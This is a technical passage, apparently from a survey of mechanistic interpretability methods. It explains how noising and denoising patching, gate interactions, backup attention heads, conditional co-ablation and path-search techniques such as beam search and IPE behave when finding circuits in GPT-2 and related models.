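Circuits can violate two of the three conditions. Monotonicity fails when some components lower the task score, as GPT-2 small's negative name movers do on IOI. If the goal is to match the full model's score instead of maximising it, even a component that raises the score can make the circuit worse by pushing its score past the model's.

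Submodularity fails because transformers compute in stages. A head that detects a repeated name contributes nothing to the answer unless a later head uses its signal. Edges depend on each other even more strictly, since an edge has no effect until the circuit contains the rest of a path through it. But redundant components give diminishing returns, so a circuit can contain both kinds of interaction.

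### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these relationships by how a receiving node combines its inputs. Besides AND and OR gates, it defines an ADDER gate, which sums independent contributions. *F* is supermodular for AND gates, submodular for OR gates and additive for ADDER gates.

Each gate is built into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. Both heads output 1, except in the ADDER version, where one outputs 1.5. Otherwise, the gates differ only in the function applied to these outputs. Every gate outputs 0 when both inputs are removed.

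| Gate | Output with both inputs | Loss from noising one input | Gain from denoising one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Noising one input at a time misses only the OR gate, and denoising misses only the AND gate. With noising, ACDC recovered one input of the OR gate and EAP recovered neither, which is the usual result for a redundant pair. Edge Pruning, which trains a keep-or-remove weight for every edge at once, also recovered one, because it penalizes circuit size and the second edge is redundant. With denoising, the three methods had the same problem on the AND gate.

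Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to illustrate an AND gate in a transformer. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because neither the head's output nor the embedding of "Peace" is enough without the other. Restoring the neuron works because its clean value already reflects everything before it, so denoising can make a late component look like the whole mechanism.

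Gates also explain why a search for a small, faithful circuit tends to leave out redundant parts. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. They measure completeness by how much damage removing the circuit does to the model. By that measure, the smallest complete circuit contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate, since cutting one input disables the gate.

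Their remedy is to run both kinds of patching. In ACDC, they add the change in divergence from noising an edge to the change from denoising it, and compare the sum with the threshold. In EAP they add two gradient scores, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run. In Edge Pruning they train two sets of weights and average them. Comparing the separate noising and denoising circuits also labels the gates:

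- Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates.
- Edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates.
- Edges found by both belong to ADDER gates.

The labels depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, some of its extra edges will be ADDER edges that the denoising circuit had no room for, and the rule will label them as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of edges.

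They tested the combined method on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. The difference was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts, because EAP is the only method that finds no OR edges.

The combined circuits also varied less between runs. The team made 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs of noising circuits disagreed on more edges than pairs of combined circuits did, by an average of 22 for ACDC, 90 for Edge Pruning and 5 for EAP. Much of this variation presumably comes from which of several interchangeable edges a method keeps.

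Faithfulness improved clearly for EAP but hardly changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning. Denoising alone gave the least faithful circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the similar faithfulness makes it hard to show a practical advantage. The second set of tests is useful mainly to researchers who want the whole mechanism, rather than just a small circuit that does the task.

The gates that ACDC found on IOI fit the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head feeding an induction head. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

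However, real components can fall between these types, and describing those that do requires a number instead of a label. For example, losing one input may do half as much damage as losing both, or an input may help in one setting and hurt in another.

### Measuring interaction

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, obtain that number from the difference between noising and denoising. Their method uses four runs of the model for a component *M*: the clean run, the corrupted run, the clean run with *M* corrupted, and the corrupted run with *M* clean. If *Y* is the task metric, then

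$$\text{noising effect} = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean, } M \text{ corrupted}),$$

$$\text{pure effect} = Y(\text{corrupted, } M \text{ clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted}),$$

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{pure effect} + \text{interaction}.$$

Denoising measures the pure effect, which passes through *M* alone while everything that bypasses *M* keeps its corrupted value. In a transformer, the residual stream and the other heads in the layer always form such a bypass. The interaction is the extra effect *M* has when the bypass is clean too. It is +1 for an input of the AND gate above, −1 for an input of the OR gate and 0 for an input of the ADDER gate. Standard patching scores come from noising, so they include the interaction without separating it from the pure effect.

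Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt, δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it, and Ψ the task metric as a function of the residual stream. Then

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

The last factor is the largest curvature of Ψ in the region between the four runs. For a one-dimensional example, let Ψ(*z*) = *z*², with *z* = 0 on the corrupted prompt, and suppose the clean prompt moves the component's output by 1 and the bypass by 3. The clean run gives (1 + 3)² = 16. Noising the component lowers this to 3² = 9, an effect of 7, while denoising it raises the corrupted run from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. The interaction is the difference, 6, which equals the bound of 1 × 3 × 2 because the second derivative of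 *z*² is 2. If both movements were ten times smaller, the interaction would be a hundred times smaller.

The bound suggests that noising and denoising should agree when the two prompts are very similar. To test this, the team used exact patching to rank all the attention heads in several models by each effect, then measured the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

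| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
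| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the clearest evidence that the choice of prompt matters, because they share a model and a task. The gender-bias prompts differ by only one pronoun, yet their correlation is well below that for agreement, so similarity between prompts is not the whole explanation. The lowest correlations come from larger models in the same family.

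A correlation across all heads also counts the order of heads that barely affect the task, so it may overstate the disagreement that matters for choosing a circuit. On IOI, however, the rankings also disagree about the most important heads, and the head with the largest pure effect ranks only twelfth by noising.

### Interactions within a set

A circuit search has to predict the effect of removing many components at once. Let *Y*(*C*) now be the metric after noising every component in a set *C*, with *Y*(∅) for the clean run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

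$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \mathrm{N}(M) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} \mathrm{X}(T),$$

where N(*M*) is the noising effect of one component and X(*T*) is the cross-interaction of a group. For two components,

$$\mathrm{X}(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(A,B) - Y(\varnothing).$$

The interaction between A and B is how much the noising effect of A changes once B is removed. It is negative for an AND gate, where removing the second input does no further damage, and positive for an OR gate, where the second input becomes essential once the first is removed. The signs are reversed for a single component's interaction with its bypass.

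The theorem shows how many cross-interactions there can be, but not that they are large, because it holds exactly for any function of a set. A set of 26 heads has 325 pairs. Each pair and each larger group of heads has its own interaction term, and one-shot ranking ignores all of these terms.

Some of the interaction terms are substantial in real models. In GPT-2 small's Greater-Than circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed early MLP blocks by replacing their outputs with averages. Removing block 1 lowered the metric by 0.374 and removing block 2 lowered it by 0.517, for a total of 0.891, but removing both lowered it by 1.107. The difference, a cross-interaction of +0.216, means that the blocks are partly redundant, so each can compensate for some of the effect of removing the other. Block 0 had negative cross-interactions with blocks 1, 2 and 3, between −0.286 and −0.391, which fits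 a chain in which the later blocks depend on its output.

On IOI, the individual noising effects of the 26 heads in the known circuit add up to 5.66, while patching all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75. The cross-interactions therefore total about −0.9, but this is the sum of larger positive and negative terms that partly cancel. Cross-interactions are negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an early head feeding it, and positive for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. The negative name movers do harm only when the S-inhibition heads are working, so removing the S-inhibition heads makes them less harmful. The positive interactions therefore don't indicate redundancy, and neither an AND nor an OR label would describe them correctly.

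The clearest failure of addition comes from removing even more. Patching all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, which is less than the 4.75 from patching the 26 circuit heads alone. The same was true on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs. If *F* is the logit difference relative to the run with all heads patched, the results are:

| Heads left clean | *F* |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
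| The 118 heads outside the circuit | −1.07 |
| The 26 circuit heads | 2.24 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

With the circuit in place, the other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44. Without it, they lower it by about 1.08 (the last digit differs from the table because of rounding). The difference between these effects is the cross-interaction of −2.52, so no single score for these heads could be right in both settings. *F* is not monotone, since adding the 118 heads to an empty circuit lowers it. It is not submodular either, since the same heads add more when the circuit is present.

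### When local ranking is safe

Ranking components by their separate effects is enough when *F* is additive. Under the interaction theory, a component does not interact with its bypass if either one has the same output on both prompts, or if the effects of changing the two add up, as they do when the rest of the network is linear apart from a constant. Attention, normalisation layers and MLP blocks are all nonlinear, so trained transformers meet the second condition only approximately. Compiled benchmark models come much closer to meeting it, because they keep each variable in a separate part of the residual stream.

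Researchers can reduce interactions by choosing prompts that differ very little, but this may hide part of the mechanism. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name. All four induction heads, which help detect the repetition, drop out of the top 26 in the noising ranking. Changing all three names returns these heads to the top 26 but also brings back the interactions.

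Close agreement between noising and denoising suggests that ranking is safe, but doesn't prove it. The two tests measure a component only when everything else is clean or everything else is corrupted. A component that depends on one partner and backs up another could show almost no interaction overall. A more direct check is to patch the excluded components together and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects. A large difference shows that the ranking missed interactions, but a small one could still result from interactions that cancel.

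The sign of the interactions matters as well as their size. If components are redundant but never depend on or harm each other, greedy search by addition keeps its 63% guarantee, while a noising-based ranking can fail completely. If components depend on each other but are never redundant, noising detects every component, while addition can fail completely. A noising-based ranking with a tight size limit might still keep only one component from each of two dependent pairs. Deleting components one at a time avoids this, because after one member of a pair is deleted, removing the other has no further effect.

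Circuits like Greater-Than contain both kinds of interaction, so neither form of protection applies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that this is infeasible for current models. They suggest using measured interactions to group components with similar roles, so that a search could test a few groups together instead of every subset.

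## Backup attention heads that one-at-a-time tests miss

Wang and colleagues came across the backup name movers while looking for heads missing from their IOI circuit. The circuit had several heads of every type, so they removed all three name movers at once to see whether there were more. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

When they repeated path patching on the logits, heads that had previously helped a little were now the main contributors. The negative name movers did less harm, and one of them, 10.7, now helped. The team labelled eight heads as backups, which had no other role in the circuit and an effect above 2%. They describe this choice as arbitrary.

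The search worked because the team had a hypothesis about which heads did the same job. Without one, they would have had to remove each of the 487,344 possible sets of three heads and score all the other heads again each time.

### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to make up for the loss of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets activations to zero and so might teach a model to tolerate missing parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout could still contribute to it in GPT-2.

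McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts and removed one layer at a time, replacing its output with values from other prompts. For each layer, they compared two quantities:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer.
- The total effect is how far that logit falls when they remove the layer and let everything after it respond.

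In most layers, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should be at least as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. Removing a middle attention layer lowered the answer's logit, but later components restored about 70% of the loss. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more to the answer than before. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit and now lowered it less.

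Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

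Some of this repair requires no change in any other component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor *S* proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens it, so the factor falls to *S*′ and every other contribution grows. If DE is the head's direct effect, then

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}.$$

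Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The new logit is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

A second cause is the loss of a correction. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, and the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons, which differ between prompts, often make much of this correction. Some attention heads also lower the logits of tokens that earlier components already favour. This is called copy suppression, and it explains part of the repair in the IOI circuit.

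A later head can also take over a removed head's job. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many components correct whatever errors remain in the prediction carried by the residual stream. On this view, the name movers usually act first, so the backups have the same correction to make only when the name movers are gone. They report that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text, and do so on IOI when given the input that the name movers normally read. But induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have such backups, so the idea can't describe every component.

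Newer models may have another source of apparent repair. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even in an intact model. The reversal is stronger when the previous layer's output is larger, so removing a layer should also remove some of the correction. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI backups.

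Single-head tests are still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will often leave the most important ones near the top of a ranking. The main risk is missing borderline heads, or heads used in narrow tasks like IOI, where repair is nearly complete.

### How much damage the backups prevent

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the repair on IOI prompts built from a single sentence template. They removed each head by setting its output to zero. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

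| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times the damage predicted by adding up their separate effects. Within each group, the name movers and the backups, the separate effects added up to slightly more than the joint loss. Most of the damage appeared only when heads from both groups were missing, so a researcher who tested combinations within only one group would not see that the separate effects underestimate the total.

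The heads' direct contributions to the logit difference show which heads compensated for the removal. Before it, the name movers contributed 2.52, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. Afterwards, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The backups offset 1.11 of the loss and the other heads 1.16, so about half of the heads' compensation came from outside the eight labelled backups. Wang and colleagues observed that the negative name movers weakened, which probably accounts for some of the other heads' share.

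Gong and colleagues also checked that the backups' response was needed. They removed the name movers and held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model, so the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

### What noising and denoising each miss

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by their individual effects on IOI, using a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names. Rank 1 is the head that helps most.

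| Heads | Rank by noising | Rank by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 | 12, 142, 10 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backups 10.10, 10.6, 10.1, 9.0 | 20, 15, 21, 128 | 4, 5, 6, 12 |
| S-inhibition head 8.6 | 1 | 133 |
| Induction heads 5.5, 6.9, 5.9, 5.8 | 2, 8, 9, 22 | 19, 52, 32, 59 |
| Duplicate-token heads 3.0, 0.1, 0.10 | 5, 14, 16 | 63, 139, 129 |
| Previous-token heads 4.11, 2.2 | 7, 26 | 62, 123 |

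The table includes the four backups that most resemble name movers. Noising ranks them between 15 and 128, while denoising ranks them between 4 and 12. Noising even makes name mover 9.6 look harmful, because patching it in the clean run raises the logit difference by 0.47.

Denoising fails on the circuit's early heads. Of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, only head 5.5 ranks in the top 26. These heads help the model detect that "John" appears twice, but the corrupted prompt contains neither "John" nor "Mary". Restoring one head's signal about the repeated name can't help later heads copy "Mary" from a prompt that doesn't contain it.

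The two rankings complement each other well. Of the 26 heads in the circuit, 23 appear in the top 26 of at least one list. The other three, the two negative name movers and backup 11.2, all lower the logit difference in the intact model, so ranking by magnitude would find them. Running both tests therefore finds most of this circuit with little compute, but the combined list would also include heads from outside the circuit and wouldn't show which heads replace which.

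### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues search for replacements directly. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a primary set of heads that the analyst already believes are important. On IOI, this is the three name movers, which leaves 141 candidates. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove one candidate, measure how much the logits change, and restore it. Repeat for every candidate.
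3. Remove the whole primary set and record the new logits as a second baseline.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate in turn and measure the change from the second baseline.
5. Subtract each candidate's effect in step 2 from its effect in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

Subtracting a head's first effect from its second filters out heads that were important all along. A head whose effect grows from 0.01 to 0.09 scores 0.08, while a head with an effect of 0.50 both times scores 0. The growth in a head's effect reflects all of its interactions with the primary set, including those that involve several primary heads at once.

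The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, *v*ᵢ the change in its logit, and *v̄* the weighted average change, the size is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2,$$

averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged and gives a size of 0. The formula doesn't use the correct answer.

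After the first clean run, the method needs 283 more evaluations on IOI, two for each candidate and one for the primary set. Scoring every head took about six seconds on one GPU for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

#### Why the intact model may not be enough

Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head. Let *q* be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing. Let *b* be a backup and *n* an irrelevant head, both with an activation of 1. The model's logits are

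$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right]w,$$

where *a_b* is the backup's activation and *w* is the contribution that the task needs. The activation of *n* doesn't appear in the formula.

In the intact model *q* = 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does. Removing *b* changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to its activation is zero. The same is true of *n*, so any score based only on a head's own activation, gradient and separate removal effect must be the same for both. Once the primary set is removed, *q* = 0 and the bracket equals *a_b*. Removing *b* then eliminates *w*, while removing *n* still changes nothing.

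The proof doesn't rule out finding backups by other means. The real backups are only partly dormant, and a researcher can also look for heads that behave alike. Ranking heads in the intact model by how closely their activity tracked the name movers' activity identified the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation. Ranking them by how strongly they attended to the correct name did slightly better, but that requires knowing what a name mover does.

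#### How well it recovers the backups

Gong and colleagues tested each ranking against the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues labelled. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores about 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
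| Effect of removing each head once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, with the wrong primary set | about 0.40 |

For the last row, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. The low score shows that the method doesn't simply find heads that matter more in any damaged model. The rescaling of the residual stream doesn't explain the result either, because holding the normalisation fixed raised the score to 0.983.

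Comparing the two states matters more than how the effects are measured. Calculating the growth in the best gradient-based score instead gave 0.938.

A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still have many errors at the top when only 8 of 141 candidates are correct. Four of the eight backup heads ranked in the top eight, and six ranked in the top 20. Some of the other high-ranking heads may also take part in the repair, since Wang and colleagues chose their cutoff arbitrarily.

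The evaluation could also be circular, because both the labels and the method depend on removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to build a second list of likely backups, made up of heads that read and copy names but contribute little to the answer. Three of its five heads were also on the original list. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the second list, compared with 0.444 for removing each head separately.

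#### Completing the circuit

Adding the method's top eight heads to an incomplete IOI circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Incompleteness here is the difference between how much the circuit's performance and the full model's performance drop when the name movers are removed. This standard is easier to meet than Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness, which considers the removal of every possible subset of the circuit's heads.

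The improvement isn't strong evidence that the method identified the right heads. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers are removed, without subtracting their earlier effect, gave a lower incompleteness of 0.18, although only one of the top eight heads was a labelled backup. A separate test favoured conditional co-ablation. Removing its top eight heads along with the name movers changed the model's output in nearly the same way as removing the labelled backups, while removing the other ranking's top eight changed it quite differently.

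Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four types of head in GPT-2 small, the correlation between a head's score and its measured contribution to repair averaged 0.12. In eight other models, the team removed four induction heads together with ten heads chosen by each method. Choosing the ten by conditional co-ablation caused, on average, 6.7 times as much damage as choosing heads at random. Choosing them by the best gradient-based score from the IOI test, applied to the intact models, caused 6.9 times as much.

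The main limit on using the method in a circuit search is that the analyst must supply the primary set. This set can be incomplete, since starting with just one name mover still gave a score of 0.94 on IOI. Including irrelevant heads does more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A search could find the primary set greedily and then look for backups, but mistakes in the first stage would carry over into the second.

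### Different kinds of backup

The eight backup heads don't all relate to the name movers in the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup's noising effect with the name movers working, and how much that effect changed after they patched all three name movers. The table combines their results with Wang and colleagues' descriptions of what the heads do.

| Head | Behaviour | Effect with name movers | Effect without them |
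|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 11.2 | Favours the repeated name | −0.359 | 0.237 |
| 9.7 | Reads the repeated name and writes against it | 0.336 | 0.364 |

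Three of the four heads that resemble name movers barely change when the name movers are removed. They seem to do similar work alongside the name movers all the time rather than acting as backups. Their low noising ranks must come from interactions with other parts of the model. Head 11.2 changes the most, from hurting the task to helping it, even though it doesn't behave like a name mover in the intact model. Searching for heads that behave like name movers would therefore miss some of the strongest backups and include heads that aren't backups.

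These results are hard to compare directly with those of Gong and colleagues because the two teams removed heads differently. Gong and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with outputs from a prompt with three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues used averages over many such prompts. When Gong and colleagues repeated their test with average values and with values drawn from other IOI prompts, their method still scored at least 0.96. The choice of replacement therefore matters little for finding the eight backups as a group, but it could change the results for individual heads.

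The teams also measured different outcomes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the difference between the two names' logits, while conditional co-ablation counts changes across the whole vocabulary. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect that Gong and colleagues measured lay along the difference between the two names. A head can therefore score highly on conditional co-ablation even if its effect on the logit difference hardly changes.

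## Searching for whole paths with thresholds, beams and exact bounds

Conditional co-ablation looks for heads that can replace each other, but it still ranks heads one at a time. Other methods score whole paths from the input embeddings to the logits.

### How edge scores can hide a path

An edge usually lies on many paths, and its score combines the effects of all of them. Suppose an edge feeds a head whose output reaches the logits by two paths. One path raises the right answer's logit by 1.0 and the other lowers it by 0.9. The edge scores only 0.1, so ranking edges by score may drop it and lose both paths. An edge can also score highly because it lies on many weak paths.

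Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measured this kind of cancellation in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, they added up the sizes of its positive and negative contributions and divided the total by the size of its net contribution. Splitting the contributions by path gave a ratio roughly three times as large as splitting them by edge. In that network, edge scores therefore leave out a lot of activity that path scores would include.

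Scoring every path is impossible in a deep model, because each layer multiplies the number of paths. GPT-2 small has about 10^17 paths, and a model with twice as many layers would have about 10^34. Path searches therefore build paths one edge at a time and discard most of them before they are complete.

### Beam search

Beam search keeps several partial solutions at once. It has one main setting, the beam width *B*, and works as follows:

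1. Start from an empty solution. In a backward path search, this is just the logits.
2. Extend every partial solution in every allowed way.
3. Score the results and keep the best *B*.
4. Repeat until the solutions are complete, then return the best one.

With *B* = 1, this is greedy search. Suppose a path's score is the product of its edge scores, and the search can step back from the logits to either X or Y:

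| First step | Score so far | Best continuation to the input | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Y | 0.5 | × 0.9 | 0.45 |

A beam of width one keeps X and ends with 0.18. A beam of width two keeps both and finds 0.45.

The extra computation is modest. With GPT-2 small's 26 options per layer and 12 layers, a beam of width ten scores at most 10 × 26 × 12 = 3,120 partial paths.

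Most of what researchers know about beam search comes from text generation, where the partial solutions are unfinished sentences. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of that field, reports that beam search consistently finds more probable sentences than greedy search but doesn't guarantee finding the most probable one. A sentence is very likely to stay in the beam if it ranks near the top at most steps, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Beam search can discard a good solution if its early steps rank too low.

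A wider beam may not help enough. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a text-generation problem with *H* steps in which beam search makes the wrong first choice and drops every alternative by the halfway point. This happens at any width up to 2^(*H*/2 − 1), which is about 520,000 for 40 steps. The example is artificial, but it shows that a moderate width is not always enough.

### Partial solutions that score zero

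Beam search can also choose sets of components. In the earlier example with four components and a budget of two, C and D are worth 1 each, while A and B are worth nothing alone and 5 together. The width decides whether the search finds A and B:

| Beam width | Kept after one component | Best pair found | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C or D | C and D | 2 |
| 2 | C and D | C and D | 2 |
| 3 | C, D and either A or B | A and B | 5 |

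A beam of width three succeeds only because A and B are the only heads tied for third place. Suppose instead that the network has 144 heads, and that the other 140 are irrelevant and also score zero. Then 142 heads tie for third place, and a search that breaks ties at random has about a 1.4% chance of picking A or B. The beam needs a width of at least 143 to guarantee that it keeps one of them, and at that width the second step tests every pair.

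Beam search therefore helps when a good partial solution scores slightly below the leaders, as Y does, but not when it scores the same as an irrelevant one. To find A and B without trying every pair, a search needs a score that reflects how good a partial solution could be once completed.

### When a path's score is a product

Such a score is easy to compute if every edge has a fixed positive value and a path's score is their product. The search starts at the input and stores only the best path to each node. In the example above, it would already have the factors 0.3 and 0.9 when it compared X with Y, so it would choose Y without a beam. This technique, dynamic programming, finds the best path in time proportional to the number of edges, however many paths there are.

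*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2023) modifies backpropagation to search for whole paths. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the local derivatives along each path and adds up the products. Replacing the addition with a maximum gives the path with the largest product. The method returns only one path, and it uses the gradient at a single input, which describes small changes better than the large changes that patching makes.

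Averaging the gradient over several inputs between a baseline and the actual prompt, as EAP-IG does, describes large changes better but breaks the shortcut. Suppose two partial paths, P and Q, arrive at the same node, and their products differ at two input points:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Rest of the path | 0.1 | 1.0 | |
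| P completed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Q completed | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.275 |

P looks better than Q at the shared node, but Q is better once both paths are complete. A search that stores only the best path to each node would therefore discard Q.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, faced this problem in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, and used greedy search instead. They start with every path from one input word to the model's output. At each layer in order, they fix the token position that keeps the combined influence of the remaining paths highest. A second pass chooses an attention head, or the connection that skips the heads, between each pair of positions.

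Their results suggest that taking earlier choices into account helps. They zeroed out every token position except the chosen ones and measured the model's accuracy on seven tasks. On all seven, choosing each layer's position based on the earlier choices gave higher accuracy than choosing the best position in each layer separately. The advantage was 3 to 12 percentage points on six tasks and 27 points on the seventh, which tests whether the model prefers "himself" or "themselves".

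Their check on how close the search came to the best path is much weaker. They compared each greedy path with 1,000 random paths, and the greedy path beat nearly all of them. But their more detailed graph has at least 10^11 paths, so millions of better paths could exist without any appearing in the sample.

### Isolating Path Effects

*IPE* (Isolating Path Effects; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) searches for paths by patching instead of using gradients. Ordinary edge patching changes the input of one component, whose new output then reaches every later component. IPE passes the change along a single path and leaves everything else as it was.

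For a path *a* → *b* → *c* → logits, let *x* be each component's normal input and *f* the function it computes. Removing the path means calculating

$$\Delta_a = -f_a(x_a), \qquad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \qquad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c),$$

and then adding Δ_c to the final residual stream to see how the answer changes. In the counterfactual version, Δ_a is the difference between *a*'s output on the corrupted prompt and its output on the clean one.

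Suppose *b* receives a total input of 5, including 2 from *a*, and outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 4, or 0 if it doesn't. Without *a*, the output of *b* falls from 1 to 0, so Δ_b = −1. If *c* halves its input, then Δ_c = −0.5. Other components that read from *b* still receive 1. The calculation runs only the components on the path, so it takes much less compute than a full run of the model.

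#### The threshold search

IPE starts at the logits and works backward, testing each component that could come before the current partial path. It removes or replaces the component's whole output, follows the change along the partial path, and measures the effect on the answer. If the effect reaches a fixed threshold, IPE adds the component to the path. A path is complete when it reaches the input embeddings.

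Unlike a beam, a threshold doesn't limit how many partial paths are kept. It could keep both X and Y, but it would also keep thousands of other paths with similar scores.

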